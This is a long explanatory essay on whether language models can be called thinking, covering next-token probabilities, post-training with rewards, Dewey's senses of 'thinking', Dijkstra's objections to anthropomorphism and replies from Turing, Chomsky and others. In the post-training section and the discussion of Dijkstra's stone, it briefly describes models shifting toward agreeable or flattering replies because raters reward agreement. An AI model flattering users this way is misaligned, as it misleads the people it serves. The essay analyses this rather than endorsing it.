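# Should language models be described as thinking? Dijkstra's objection to anthropomorphism and the functional reply

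## What a language model computes and what "thinking" could mean here

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who build, sell and use them often say that a model thinks, knows, believes, wants, understands or reasons. Some researchers and philosophers think at least some of these words are literally correct. Others follow the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that nobody should use such words to describe machines. The two groups seldom disagree about what the program computes.

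### From text to probabilities and back

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe these as whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text then splits into one factor per token:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This factorisation is a rule of probability and requires no assumption about language, so a program that could compute every factor on the right could also compute the probability of any text by multiplying them. A language model computes these factors by assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position, given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called a conditional token distribution.

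Take a context that consists of a few emails followed by the words "The meeting is on", and shrink the vocabulary to three tokens: "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday". The network first computes a score for each, which engineers call a logit. Let the scores be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total:

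pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

e² is about 7.389, e¹ is about 2.718 and e⁰ is exactly 1, which add up to about 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.665 for "Tuesday", 0.245 for "Wednesday" and 0.090 for "Thursday".

During training, the developers already know how the passage continues, because they took it from an existing text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Tuesday", the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41; if it is "Thursday", the loss is about 2.41. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss over the whole collection of text.

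Suppose writers continue a certain context with "Tuesday" 70 per cent of the time, "Wednesday" 20 per cent and "Thursday" 10 per cent. In that context, this loss is lowest on average when the model assigns them probabilities of exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on text alone therefore pushes a model towards the frequencies in the text, so it is accurate to say that the model estimates them.

A separate step then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this makes the text generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "Wednesday" would turn up about one time in four. Developers can also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Tuesday" rises to about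 0.867. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

The software then appends the chosen token to the context, runs the network on the longer sequence and picks another token, repeating this until it picks an end marker. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is in the context, "Darwin" is a likely second. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with a single sample from it. Someone who sees "Wednesday" on the screen cannot tell whether it was the model's most probable token or a less probable one that had a one-in-four chance of being picked.

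### What post-training changes

A language model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers add post-training, which uses examples, ratings or rewards to change the model's outputs. In instruction tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good responses. Developers keep the same loss, so the model still estimates a distribution, but it is now the distribution of a curated set of responses.

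With ratings and rewards the goal itself is different. People compare two replies, or a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, and the optimisation procedure makes high-scoring replies more probable. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as the average, over prompts and the model's own replies, of

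reward / c − divergence from the reference model

The constant c sets how much the reward counts, and the divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the model's distribution before this stage. Only the divergence term ties the model to what it learned from text.

Suppose each of the three weekdays is a complete reply, with starting probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that the user has hinted at Thursday, that raters like agreeable replies and give "Thursday" a reward of 1 and the others 0, and that c is 0.5. To get the distribution that maximises the objective, we multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/c) and rescale the results, which amounts to adding 2 to the score for "Thursday". The scores are now 2, 1 and 2, and the probabilities are about 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The probability of "Thursday" has risen from 0.090 to 0.422 although the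 emails are the same, because it now combines an estimate of how often writers would continue the text that way with the raters' taste.

Measurements on real models support this. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70 per cent, about 70 per cent are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, systematically broke this calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's before-and-after measurements for GPT-4,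 which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that in conversation, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Rewards are not the only cause of poor calibration, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models also become poorly calibrated when they write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

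Post-training does not erase the effects of earlier training. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, with no reward for near misses. A model that already produced the line in about 3.5 per cent of its samples learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned it. When close attempts earned partial credit, the outcome depended less on how often a model produced the line at the start. But the original text predictor does not survive unchanged either, because post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin points out.

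For a present-day chatbot, then, "it estimates conditional token distributions" describes the output format more exactly than the training goal. The model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but if it was trained on rewards, those probabilities don't simply estimate frequencies in a body of text. There is a separate dispute about how much even the pure prediction objective implies about a model's abilities.

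Developers give many recent models additional post-training so that they generate text before the answer, in the same token-by-token loop. Companies often market these intermediate tokens as the model's "thinking" or "chain of thought", but those names don't settle whether the tokens are thoughts.

### Several things called thinking

English speakers use "think" to mean different things, and arguments about language models shift between these meanings. The American philosopher John Dewey sorted the meanings in *How We Think* (1910), a book for schoolteachers, and his categories are still useful.

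Sometimes "thinking" means solving a problem step by step. Dewey describes a traveller at a fork in an unfamiliar road who looks for signs, searches his memory and perhaps climbs a tree to see further. Dewey counts this as thinking because each step grows out of the one before and supports the next, unlike the steps in a string of loose associations.

At other times "thinking" means holding a belief. In Dewey's example, "I thought you went by the house," the speaker need not have worked anything out. People pick up many beliefs without ever considering the grounds for them. But a belief, unlike a sentence that a person merely recites, has to affect what else the person thinks and does. Dewey observes that someone who believes the world is flat is committed to certain views about the heavenly bodies and about where ships can sail, and will act accordingly.

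"Thinking" can also mean having conscious thoughts, as when we ask what someone is thinking about. Daydreaming is thinking in this sense, even though it solves no problem and the dreamer doesn't believe what they imagine.

In adult humans these usually occur together, and Dewey's description of reflective thought, as a conscious and voluntary effort to rest belief on reasons, includes all of them. In machines, some can occur without the others. A pocket calculator works through a long division in steps, for example, but hardly anyone supposes that it is aware of what it is doing.

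Philosophers disagree about how far belief, reasoning and consciousness depend on one another. Millière and Buckner discuss the three separately in language models, but they also show that some definitions make one depend on another. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. If reasoning also requires beliefs, as accounts of this kind tend to hold, a system without beliefs cannot reason, however many correct steps it generates. Less demanding accounts require only that transitions between internal states follow a general procedure, whatever the subject matter. An argument that models lack beliefs therefore counts against step-by-step reasoning only if one accepts the more demanding kind of account.

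Opinion is most lopsided on consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 3.39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. The survey predates ChatGPT. Even if the same majority holds today, philosophers who reject AI consciousness can consistently say that a model solves problems in steps or has beliefs.

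### Truth, usefulness and harm

People who object to mental vocabulary for machines often call it anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something non-human. As Freire and colleagues define the term, a person who treats a system as if it had human-like understanding is anthropomorphising, whether or not the system's design and behaviour justify the attribution. Showing that a description of a language model is anthropomorphic therefore does not show that it is mistaken. A narrower term, the ELIZA effect, covers cases where people read more into a program than its mechanism justifies. It is named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Jurafsky and Martin recount that some users became so absorbed that they asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

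Whether such a description is true, whether it is useful and whether it misleads are separate questions. "The sun rises at six" is false as astronomy, but it is useful for planning a morning and harmless. Jurafsky and Martin, explaining random sampling, write of "tokens that the model thinks have a high probability". The phrase avoids a clumsier one and is unlikely to convince a student that the network ponders its vocabulary. Conversely, "the model worked through the problem" might be true in the step-by-step sense and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean conscious effort.

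Suppose an assistant program reads an email thread in which the organiser first proposes Tuesday and later moves the meeting to Wednesday. The program sends everyone a reminder for Tuesday, and somebody explains the mix-up by saying, "The model thought the meeting was on Tuesday."

The speaker almost certainly means belief, as in Dewey's sentence about the house. She need not mean that the model worked out the date, let alone experienced anything while doing so. Whether her remark is true depends on what belief requires and on what happened inside the program. On one view, it would be true if some internal state encoded the wrong day and also shaped other outputs, so that the same program would choose Tuesday if asked to book a room. It would be a poor description if the model had given "Wednesday" the higher probability but the sampler happened to draw "Tuesday", an error that a second run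 would probably not repeat. "The program drew a token from a conditional token distribution" describes both cases accurately, so it does not distinguish them.

Her remark may be useful even if it is not literally true, because it directs her colleagues to the outdated email and gives them a reason to check the room booking. It may also mislead them into expecting the model to remember a correction, as a person who thought the meeting was on Tuesday normally would. The model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so a new conversation over the same emails can produce the same mistake unless the product stores the correction and puts it back into the context.

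## Dijkstra's arguments against mental words for machines

Edsger Dijkstra (1930–2002) was a Dutch computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, in 1972. He worked for much of his career on how a programmer can be certain that a program is correct. He also wrote more than a thousand manuscripts, which people still cite by his initials and the number he gave each one, such as EWD854 or EWD1036. In these manuscripts, he objected to mental vocabulary for machines for more than twenty years. Dijkstra (1975), in *How do we tell truths that might hurt?*, called anthropomorphic terminology for computing systems "a symptom of professional immaturity", and he repeated the phrase at the end of the century in his talk *Computing Science*.

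Dijkstra's 1975 text is a list of opinions, and it gives no reasons for his objection to anthropomorphism. He gave his reasons in other manuscripts. Some concern only people who write programs, while others would apply to any machine, or even to an amoeba.

### The submarine comparison

Most people know Dijkstra's view from a single sentence. In the version on the University of Scranton's page *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)*, asking if computers think is "no more interesting than" asking if submarines swim. Michigan Tech's page *Interesting Quotes* has "just like" instead. The wording in Dijkstra's own manuscripts is different and varies from one manuscript to the next.

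Dijkstra was already using the comparison in *The fruits of misunderstanding* (EWD854, 1983). An editor had asked him for a popular article on whether machines can think. Dijkstra declined, saying he thought the question "as ill-posed and uninteresting as" the question "Can submarines swim?" The editor, a social scientist, answered that he found the submarine question very interesting too.

In his November 1984 keynote address, *The threats to computing science* (EWD898), Dijkstra said that Alan Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, and called that question "about as relevant as" whether submarines can swim. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (EWD936), a 1985 talk to a lunch meeting of philosophers, he called it "just as relevant as the equally burning question" about submarines. He told the story of the editor again in *How unimportant it is whether submarines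 can swim* (EWD1056), which Henk-Jan van Tuyl (2012) translated into English. One revision of that translation uses the wording "just as unimportant as".

Dijkstra calls the question "ill-posed" only in the 1983 wording. This is a separate criticism from calling it unimportant, since an unimportant question can still have a definite answer. An ill-posed question has none as it stands, perhaps because nobody has fixed what would count as a yes. The popular version keeps only the complaint that the question is uninteresting. Dijkstra doesn't say in any of these passages that machines cannot think, nor does he explain what makes the question ill-posed. Many readers take him to mean that it is only a question about the word "think", but that reading has its own difficulties.

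He came closer to calling the claim false when he discussed *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, a popular book by Edmund Berkeley from the early computer age. In EWD936, Dijkstra calls the title preposterous and proposes two companion volumes, one about machines that fall in love and one about machines that believe in God. The joke depends on the idea that thinking comes with love and faith, as it does in people. But someone who uses "think" to mean solving a problem step by step claims nothing about love, and could find the companion volumes absurd while still defending Berkeley's title.

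### The eager stone and the film of the amoeba

Dijkstra told the philosophers that anthropomorphic thinking doesn't help explain anything, and he illustrated this with a mock history of physics. In his telling, the ancient Greeks said that a stone falls because it wants to reach the centre of the earth, where stones belong, and that heavier stones are heavier because they are more eager to get there. Galileo then found that heavy stones fall no faster than light ones, so defenders of the theory had to add that heavier stones, despite their greater desire, are also lazier. Eight years earlier, in *On Webster, Users, Bugs and Aristotle* (1977), Dijkstra had suggested that mental words in computing are a sign of a science still in its Aristotelian stage.

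The repair is funny because it is so easy. Oddly, though, it has the same structure as the correct answer. Gravity pulls a stone of mass m with a force of m × g, and the stone's acceleration is that force divided by its mass:

a = (m × g) / m = g

The mass cancels, so without air every stone accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. If "eagerness" stands for the force and "laziness" for the inertia, Dijkstra's last sentence is nearly right. But we can learn how eager a stone is only by watching it fall, while a physicist can measure force and inertia separately, by hanging the stone from a spring and by pushing it along a smooth floor, and might have found that they didn't cancel.

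On this reading, an explanation is faulty if nobody can check it independently, which may or may not be true of a mental explanation of a machine. "The model flattered the user because it wanted approval" explains as little as the stone's eagerness if the flattery is the only evidence that the model wanted approval. "The model thought the meeting was on Tuesday" is a better explanation if it correctly predicts which day the same program would book a room for. The stone is therefore a good warning, but it does not establish Dijkstra's general conclusion that such descriptions do not help.

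Dijkstra went on to argue that mental words for machines also do harm. He said that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible compared with the differences. When we describe the thing in human terms, "we immediately lose our control over which human connotations we drag into the picture". Since most of those connotations don't fit, the description misleads more than it helps. A speaker may intend only one small similarity, but the listener understands the word with all its usual associations.

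Dijkstra's evidence was the audience's reaction to a film shown one afternoon to the science section of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. The film, shot through a microscope and slightly speeded up, showed living amoebae. For a long time the audience saw grey blots drifting without a pattern, and Dijkstra was rather bored. Then an amoeba in the middle of the screen began to divide. Its halves moved apart until only a thin thread connected them, and they seemed to pull harder and harder at either end. When the thread broke, a hundred scientists sighed with relief. Dijkstra says they had all felt, more in their bones than in their brains, how much the two creatures "wanted" to get loose.

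The scientists knew what an amoeba is and still reacted as they did, so the story counts against the claim that experts can use mental words without risk. However, it is one man's recollection of a single film, and he doesn't suggest that anyone came away with a false belief about amoebae. The scientists were also reacting to moving pictures rather than a description, so a rule about vocabulary would not have prevented their reaction. Dijkstra himself did not always keep to such a rule. In EWD854 he describes the trees in his garden as restless, then points out the word a few sentences later and says it was unintentional.

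Dijkstra gives one example from his own field of terminology that he thinks did lasting damage. A group of computer scientists divided the relationship between a program component and its surroundings into the "obligations" of the surroundings and the "responsibilities" of the component. By his account, they worked on this for several years before discovering that the distinction made no sense. He names no one and gives no details, so it is hard to tell whether the moral words caused the mistake or were incidental to it.

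### Imagining a program at work

Dijkstra gave more space to an argument specific to programming. He used the term "operational reasoning" for trying to understand a program by imagining its executions: it reads one number, compares it with another, then jumps back to the beginning. He wanted programmers to reason about the program's text instead, as a mathematician reasons about a formula, and to temporarily ignore that a computer can run it.

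The two methods can differ enormously in the work they take. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gives a pair of instructions that operate on two numbers, r and dd:

1. Halve dd.
2. If dd is now less than or equal to r, subtract dd from r.

We start with r = 10 and dd = 12. Halving dd gives 6, which is less than 10, so we subtract it and r becomes 4. Halving dd again gives 3, and subtracting that leaves r = 1. This is a form of long division, and 1 is the remainder when we divide 10 by 3.

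If a program carries out the pair 20 times, it either subtracts or does not each time, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths through it. Each path can occur, given suitable starting numbers. Imagining one path per second without stopping would take about 12 days. With 40 repetitions instead of 20, it would take almost 35,000 years.

Suppose we want to show that if r starts out at least 0 and less than dd, the same is true at the end. Dijkstra's proof looks at a single use of the two instructions. Beforehand, 0 ≤ r < dd. After the halving, dd is half what it was, so 0 ≤ r < 2 × dd. There are two cases:

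- If dd ≤ r, then r lies between dd and 2 × dd. The program subtracts dd, which leaves r at least 0 and less than dd.
- If dd > r, the program does not subtract, and r is less than dd already.

Either way, 0 ≤ r < dd is true again. To extend the proof from one use to twenty, we need a rule for joining proofs, which Lampson (2023) gives in the notation of Hoare logic. There, {P} c {Q} means that if P is true before command c, then Q is true after it. Together, {P} c₁ {R} and {R} c₂ {Q} imply {P} c₁; c₂ {Q}, because nothing changes between the two commands. In the example, P, R and Q are all the statement 0 ≤ r < dd, so the same two cases cover every path, and they would also cover 40 branches. Even if the 20 branches were all different, this kind of proof would need two cases for each, or 40 in total.

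Running the program on examples doesn't solve the problem. *Notes on Structured Programming* describes a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence comes from this discussion.

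Dijkstra made the same point with a puzzle in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), EWD1036. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8-by-8 board. One could try every arrangement, or one could colour the board like a chessboard and notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the board. This argument does not involve any particular arrangement, and it also works for every larger board with sides of even length.

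Dijkstra argued that mental vocabulary leads programmers to use operational reasoning. In his account, a programmer who says that a component wants something puts herself in its place. Because people experience themselves as living through time, she then pictures what the component does moment by moment and has to deal with an explosion of cases. He once walked into a conference lecture, heard the speaker describe two parts of a computer network in a sentence that began "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", and walked out again.

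The mathematics here is sound, but the psychological claim is much less certain. Dijkstra recalled in *Computing Science* that about a tenth of the students in a course he taught in the 1960s had great trouble with recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. All of them had already learned FORTRAN, and they could understand a program only by visualising what happened when it ran. He blamed FORTRAN and the way people taught it, without mentioning mental words, so programmers can evidently fall into operational reasoning without using such words. He also doesn't describe anyone who began to write proofs after they stopped saying "wants".

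### The debate of 1989

*Communications of the ACM* printed a version of EWD1036 with seven replies and an answer from Dijkstra as a debate, *Teaching Computing Science* (Dijkstra, Parnas and colleagues, 1989). Several of the critics defended operational thinking. William Scherlis argued that a good problem solver needs many methods, including an informal sense of what a program does when it runs. Jacques Cohen pointed to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians had proved by having a computer check a large number of cases, and wrote that an exhaustive search is the only hope for some problems.

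Terry Winograd asked how one could specify the drawing program on his computer without thinking about its behaviour, such as what should happen if the user drags the cursor out of the window while drawing a rectangle. Richard Karp quoted a colleague, John Ousterhout, who thought large programs were "inherently unspecifiable" because often nobody has a clear idea of how they should behave until they run and do something unwelcome.

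Dijkstra answered that a specification works as a firewall between two problems, which he called the pleasantness problem and the correctness problem. The pleasantness problem is whether we would like a machine that meets the specification, and it calls for psychology and experiment. The correctness problem is how to build such a machine, and it calls for the manipulation of symbols. This division is reasonable, but Winograd's question belongs to the pleasantness problem, where people do have to think about behaviour.

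Two of the critics agreed with Dijkstra about vocabulary. David Parnas recalled that his engineering teachers had repeatedly shown students that anthropomorphic analogies were foolish, and said that no engineer discusses how much the electrons want to reach the other side of a capacitor. Richard Hamming wanted to suppress all anthropomorphic words because they mislead beginners. Yet Parnas insisted that proofs and testing are both necessary, and Hamming called Dijkstra's wish to turn programming into mathematics foolish. One can evidently reject mental vocabulary without accepting the argument about operational reasoning. Hamming's reason is much closer to the argument about unwanted connotations.

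### New machines and old words

Dijkstra also argued that computers are too new to be understood by analogy. People ordinarily deal with something unfamiliar by relating it to what they know, and he agreed that this works well enough while things change slowly. But he thought computers were a "radical novelty", too unlike anything earlier for old concepts to fit. EWD1036 gives two reasons. The first is that half an hour of computing is more than a billion times as long as a microsecond, and a programmer has to bridge that range with a single technique. The second is that computers are digital, so changing one bit in a program can alter everything it does, whereas pressing a pencil a little harder makes the line only a little thicker. When we use mental words for computers, we tend to understand these discontinuous machines by comparison with ourselves, and we are used to thinking of ourselves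 as continuous. Dijkstra recommended approaching computers with a blank mind, as one might learn a foreign language without translating it into one's own.

More than thirty years later, Mark Guzdial, a University of Michigan professor who studies how people learn to program, answered in *Communications of the ACM* that this is probably impossible. He relies on constructivism, the theory that people learn by connecting new experiences to earlier ones. Students who fail to make the connection may memorise enough to pass an exam, but they can't use what they have memorised. He and two colleagues were also studying videos of students working with recursive programs. The students talked about a function that was "going" until something "stopped" it, and about execution on the way down and on the way back up, although a computation has no up or down. Guzdial concedes that Dijkstra was right that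 all such metaphors have limits.

Guzdial's reply is strong against the advice about the blank mind, which Dijkstra gave no evidence that anyone can follow. It is weaker as a defence of mental vocabulary, because most of Guzdial's examples are about movement and place. Teachers also say that a program "says" something, but a person could accept everything Guzdial reports about learning and still prefer "the function goes back up" to "the function knows it has finished".

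Dijkstra's claim about small changes drew objections in the 1989 debate. Parnas noted that older machines can also be very sensitive, since a slight change in frequency near a resonance may make a structure collapse. Scherlis observed that designers of large software systems deliberately build them so that a modest change in what users want needs only a modest amount of new work.

### A ban, and the people who ignored it

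The milder of Dijkstra's practical proposals in EWD1036 was to say "error" instead of "bug". Calling a mistake a bug makes it seem to have crept in while the programmer was looking elsewhere, while "error" makes it clear that the programmer made it. He added that a program with only one bug counts as almost correct, but a program with an error is wrong.

Dijkstra's stricter proposal was that teachers should never describe parts of programs or pieces of equipment in anthropomorphic terms, or let their students do so. He suggested that departments consider fines of a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for faculty, and predicted that one semester would bring in enough for two scholarships. The scale of fines is obviously a joke, but he was serious about the ban. He wrote that he had come across programs described as wanting, knowing, expecting and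 believing things, and that each time this had caused avoidable confusion.

Programmers kept using mental words for their programs. Pratt (2002), in a message to a mailing list for users of the programming system Squeak just after Dijkstra's death, recalled the five-dollar fine and thought it strange. He and his readers all knew documentation written in the first person, as if by the component it described, such as "I am a FooBar, and I like to foo around with bars."

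The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defends the habit more fully in its entry *Anthropomorphization*. Its examples include a protocol handler that "got confused" and two circuit boards that fight over a signal. According to the entry, the people who talk like this are often those who best understand how the machines work, and they don't feel sympathy for their programs or believe they are alive. One of its explanations is that a programmer who says the code got confused may mean that he was confused when he wrote it, and that this wording gives him enough distance to look at the mistake calmly. This directly answers Dijkstra's worry that such language hides who is to blame. The entry gives no evidence beyond its authors' acquaintance with programmers.

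Dijkstra's argument never depended on speakers being naive, so it still applies if these speakers are, as described, using the words knowingly as shorthand. The speaker who said "this guy" surely knew that he was talking about network equipment, and the scientists at the Academy knew that they were watching amoebae. Speakers who understand the machine may also have listeners who know less. "The handler got confused" saves time among colleagues who have all read the code, but a customer who reads it may expect the machine to be more careful in future.

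According to the Jargon File, these programmers anthropomorphize mainly because they hold "a mechanistic view of human behavior". They see people as biological machines, so they find it no more absurd to say that a program wants to enter an endless loop than to say that they themselves want chocolate. The entry even defends saying that a stone wants to move towards the centre of the earth.

In EWD936, Dijkstra wrote that when people use mental words for machines, they also begin to describe one another as machines, which he called a more serious by-product. His example was the literature on computer-assisted learning, in which he thought education had shrunk to the training of conditioned reflexes. In that literature, he complained, Pavlov's dog was an adequate picture of humanity, though he said from close observation that it was a poor picture even of a dog. The programmers in the Jargon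 File cheerfully hold the view of people that he feared, so this is no objection to them. For everyone else, the objection depends on whether mental words for machines change how people see one another, which researchers have begun to study.

### What applies to a trained network

Dijkstra made these arguments about programs that people write line by line. We can only infer whether they apply to large language models, and some apply much better than others.

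The argument about operational reasoning loses most of its force for language models. It depends on the claim that mental words keep programmers from using a better method, and that method needs both the text of the program and a specification. In EWD1036, Dijkstra calls a program without a specification "no more than half a conjecture", because there is nothing to prove about it. A language model includes some ordinary program text, and one can prove things about it, for example that softmax always produces positive numbers that add up to 1. But such a proof does not show whether an assistant program will name the right day for a meeting. That depends on the weights, which come from training and not from a specification.

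The specification is also hard to imagine, because people can't write down in logical notation what makes a reply to an email good. Ousterhout's remark about unspecifiable programs is close to this point, though he had operating systems in mind. Post-training goes further and removes Dijkstra's firewall altogether, because no one at any stage writes a specification that would separate what people like from how the machine achieves it. Raters who prefer one reply to another are answering his pleasantness question, and the optimisation procedure uses their answers to change the weights directly.

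Developers and researchers therefore have to run the system and look at the results, which Dijkstra thought inadequate. His warning about testing still holds, and there are even more cases to check. Even with a vocabulary of just three tokens, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible replies of 20 tokens, and no simple statement like 0 ≤ r < dd covers them all. A model that answers a thousand test questions correctly may fail on the next. But describing that model as believing something is unlikely to distract anyone from proving it correct, since no such proof is available.

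Dijkstra's case for radical novelty applies only partly to language models. He wrote that in computing small changes and small effects would never go hand in hand. In a network they often do, and training relies on it. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the score for "Wednesday" from 1 to 1.01 moves its probability only from about 0.245 to about 0.247. But when the software picks a token, a tiny change can alter a close choice, and every later token then depends on the one it picked. Developers also train these models on human writing, so human words may suit them better than they suited the machines of 1988. Dijkstra would probably not have counted that as progress, because he thought it rather silly to use machines to mimic the human mind and said he would sooner have them mimic something better.

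His point about the word "bug" needs some adjustment for trained models, because a bad answer usually can't be traced to a faulty line for which a programmer could take the blame. But people still chose the texts, the ratings and the rewards. A description such as "the raters rewarded agreement" includes those choices, unlike "the model gave in to the user".

The argument about connotations concerns speakers and listeners, so it doesn't depend on specifications, proofs, a theory of programming or how the machine works. The colleagues in the Tuesday example may expect the model to remember a correction, whatever the speaker meant. At the Academy, a grey blot under a microscope was enough to prompt such assumptions. A language model probably prompts more of them than anything Dijkstra knew, because it produces fluent sentences in the first person.

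One premise of that argument needs fresh support. Dijkstra assumed that the likeness between a person and a thing is always negligible compared with the differences. That was easy to accept for a stone or for two machines on a network. For a system that can solve problems in steps and answer questions about what it has read, we have to check each supposed likeness separately, and a mental word may have some connotations that hold and others that fail, such as remembering a correction. A speaker can also limit misunderstanding by saying which connotations she means, as in "It had the wrong day from the old email, and it will make the same mistake tomorrow unless we delete that email."

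## Whether "can machines think?" is only a question about words

Colleagues may disagree about whether an assistant program "thought" the meeting was on Tuesday, then stop once the speaker explains what she meant to imply by the word. If every argument about thinking machines ended this way, they would all be arguments about a word. Many readers take Dijkstra's comparison with submarines to mean that "can machines think?" is only a question about words, though he never said so explicitly.

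The case for this reading starts with submarines. Engineers know that a propeller moves a submarine by pushing water backwards, and that nothing on the hull strokes or kicks. Nintil's blog post *All aboard the Turing Submarine* points out that swimming usually means moving through water by moving parts of the body, and on that definition submarines don't swim. If "swim" means any self-propelled movement through water, they do. Two people who use these different definitions couldn't settle their disagreement by inspecting a submarine, because they already agree on the facts about it.

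The linguist Noam Chomsky applied the idea to computers. In a passage on Quotewise, a collection of quotations, he compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese with asking whether aeroplanes can fly or robots can murder. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact", because we decide whether to extend an ordinary word by metaphor. He adds that we could even say people fly, since the Olympic long-jump champion falls short of the champion chicken by only an order of magnitude. According to a Smithsonian Magazine article that Nintil quotes, Chomsky has also used the example of submarines, which we don't require to swim and which are no less of an achievement if they can't do the backstroke.

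But "Does it swim?" can also be a question of fact. If a sonar operator detects something twelve metres long moving at five knots and asks whether it is swimming, she wants to know whether it is a whale or a submarine, and she can find out. Dijkstra's comparison sounds decisive because everyone who hears it already knows the relevant facts about submarines. People still don't know a good deal about language models, including much of what happens between the input text and the scores, so some who ask whether the models think may be asking a question of fact.

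### What Turing replaced and what he predicted

Dijkstra criticised Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, for seeking criteria to settle whether machines can think. But Turing was nearly as impatient with the question as Dijkstra, and called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

Turing first considered defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use, but that would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper he asked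 whether a digital computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program could play the machine's part well, with a man as the other player.

This replaces the question and does not define thinking. Harnad (2008) writes in *The Annotation Game* that Turing goes on to consider whether machines can do what thinkers like us can do, which we can observe. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that ought to be called thinking, but so differently from a man that it would lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Losing the game would therefore prove little about a machine, although winning would count in its favor.

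The objection would have no force if "thinking" meant nothing apart from the game, so Turing probably did not believe there was nothing to discover. Goncalves (2020), in a doctoral thesis, reads him as a realist who conjectured that the human mind-brain is mechanical and who intended to build a digital replica of it. On that reading, Turing objected to how people had framed the question.

Turing then predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

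A change in the use of words is very different from a change in opinion. Turing's paper still speaks of a "human computer", a person who calculates with paper and a book of rules. The word "computer" has since passed almost entirely to machines, without anyone having to discover anything about machines. A change in educated opinion would mean that people had come to believe something new about them. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Turing, used this distinction to argue that if he were concerned only with the state of English in A.D. 2000, there would be no problem, and people would not feel "surprised and a little hurt" by his suggestion. Their hurt is good evidence that they heard a claim about machines and themselves, though they could have misunderstood what Turing meant.

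The second prediction has come true only in a loose sense. People say that a slow computer is thinking and no one corrects them, but anyone who means it literally should still expect to be contradicted. Prospect (2026) describes some people who say we will have to credit chatbots with minds of their own and others who think even the term "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer for a conjuring trick. Turing's remark about the Gallup poll implies that even complete agreement would not have answered the original question.

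### Wittgenstein on what we say thinks

Chomsky's word "decision" suggests that speakers are free to choose whether to extend "think" to machines. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein also denied that the question calls for an experiment, but gave a different account of how the word works. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, quote a passage from his *Blue Book* that sets "Could a machine think?" beside "Can a machine have toothache?" People are inclined to say that a machine can't have toothache, but nobody reaches that conclusion by examining many machines and finding that none has it.

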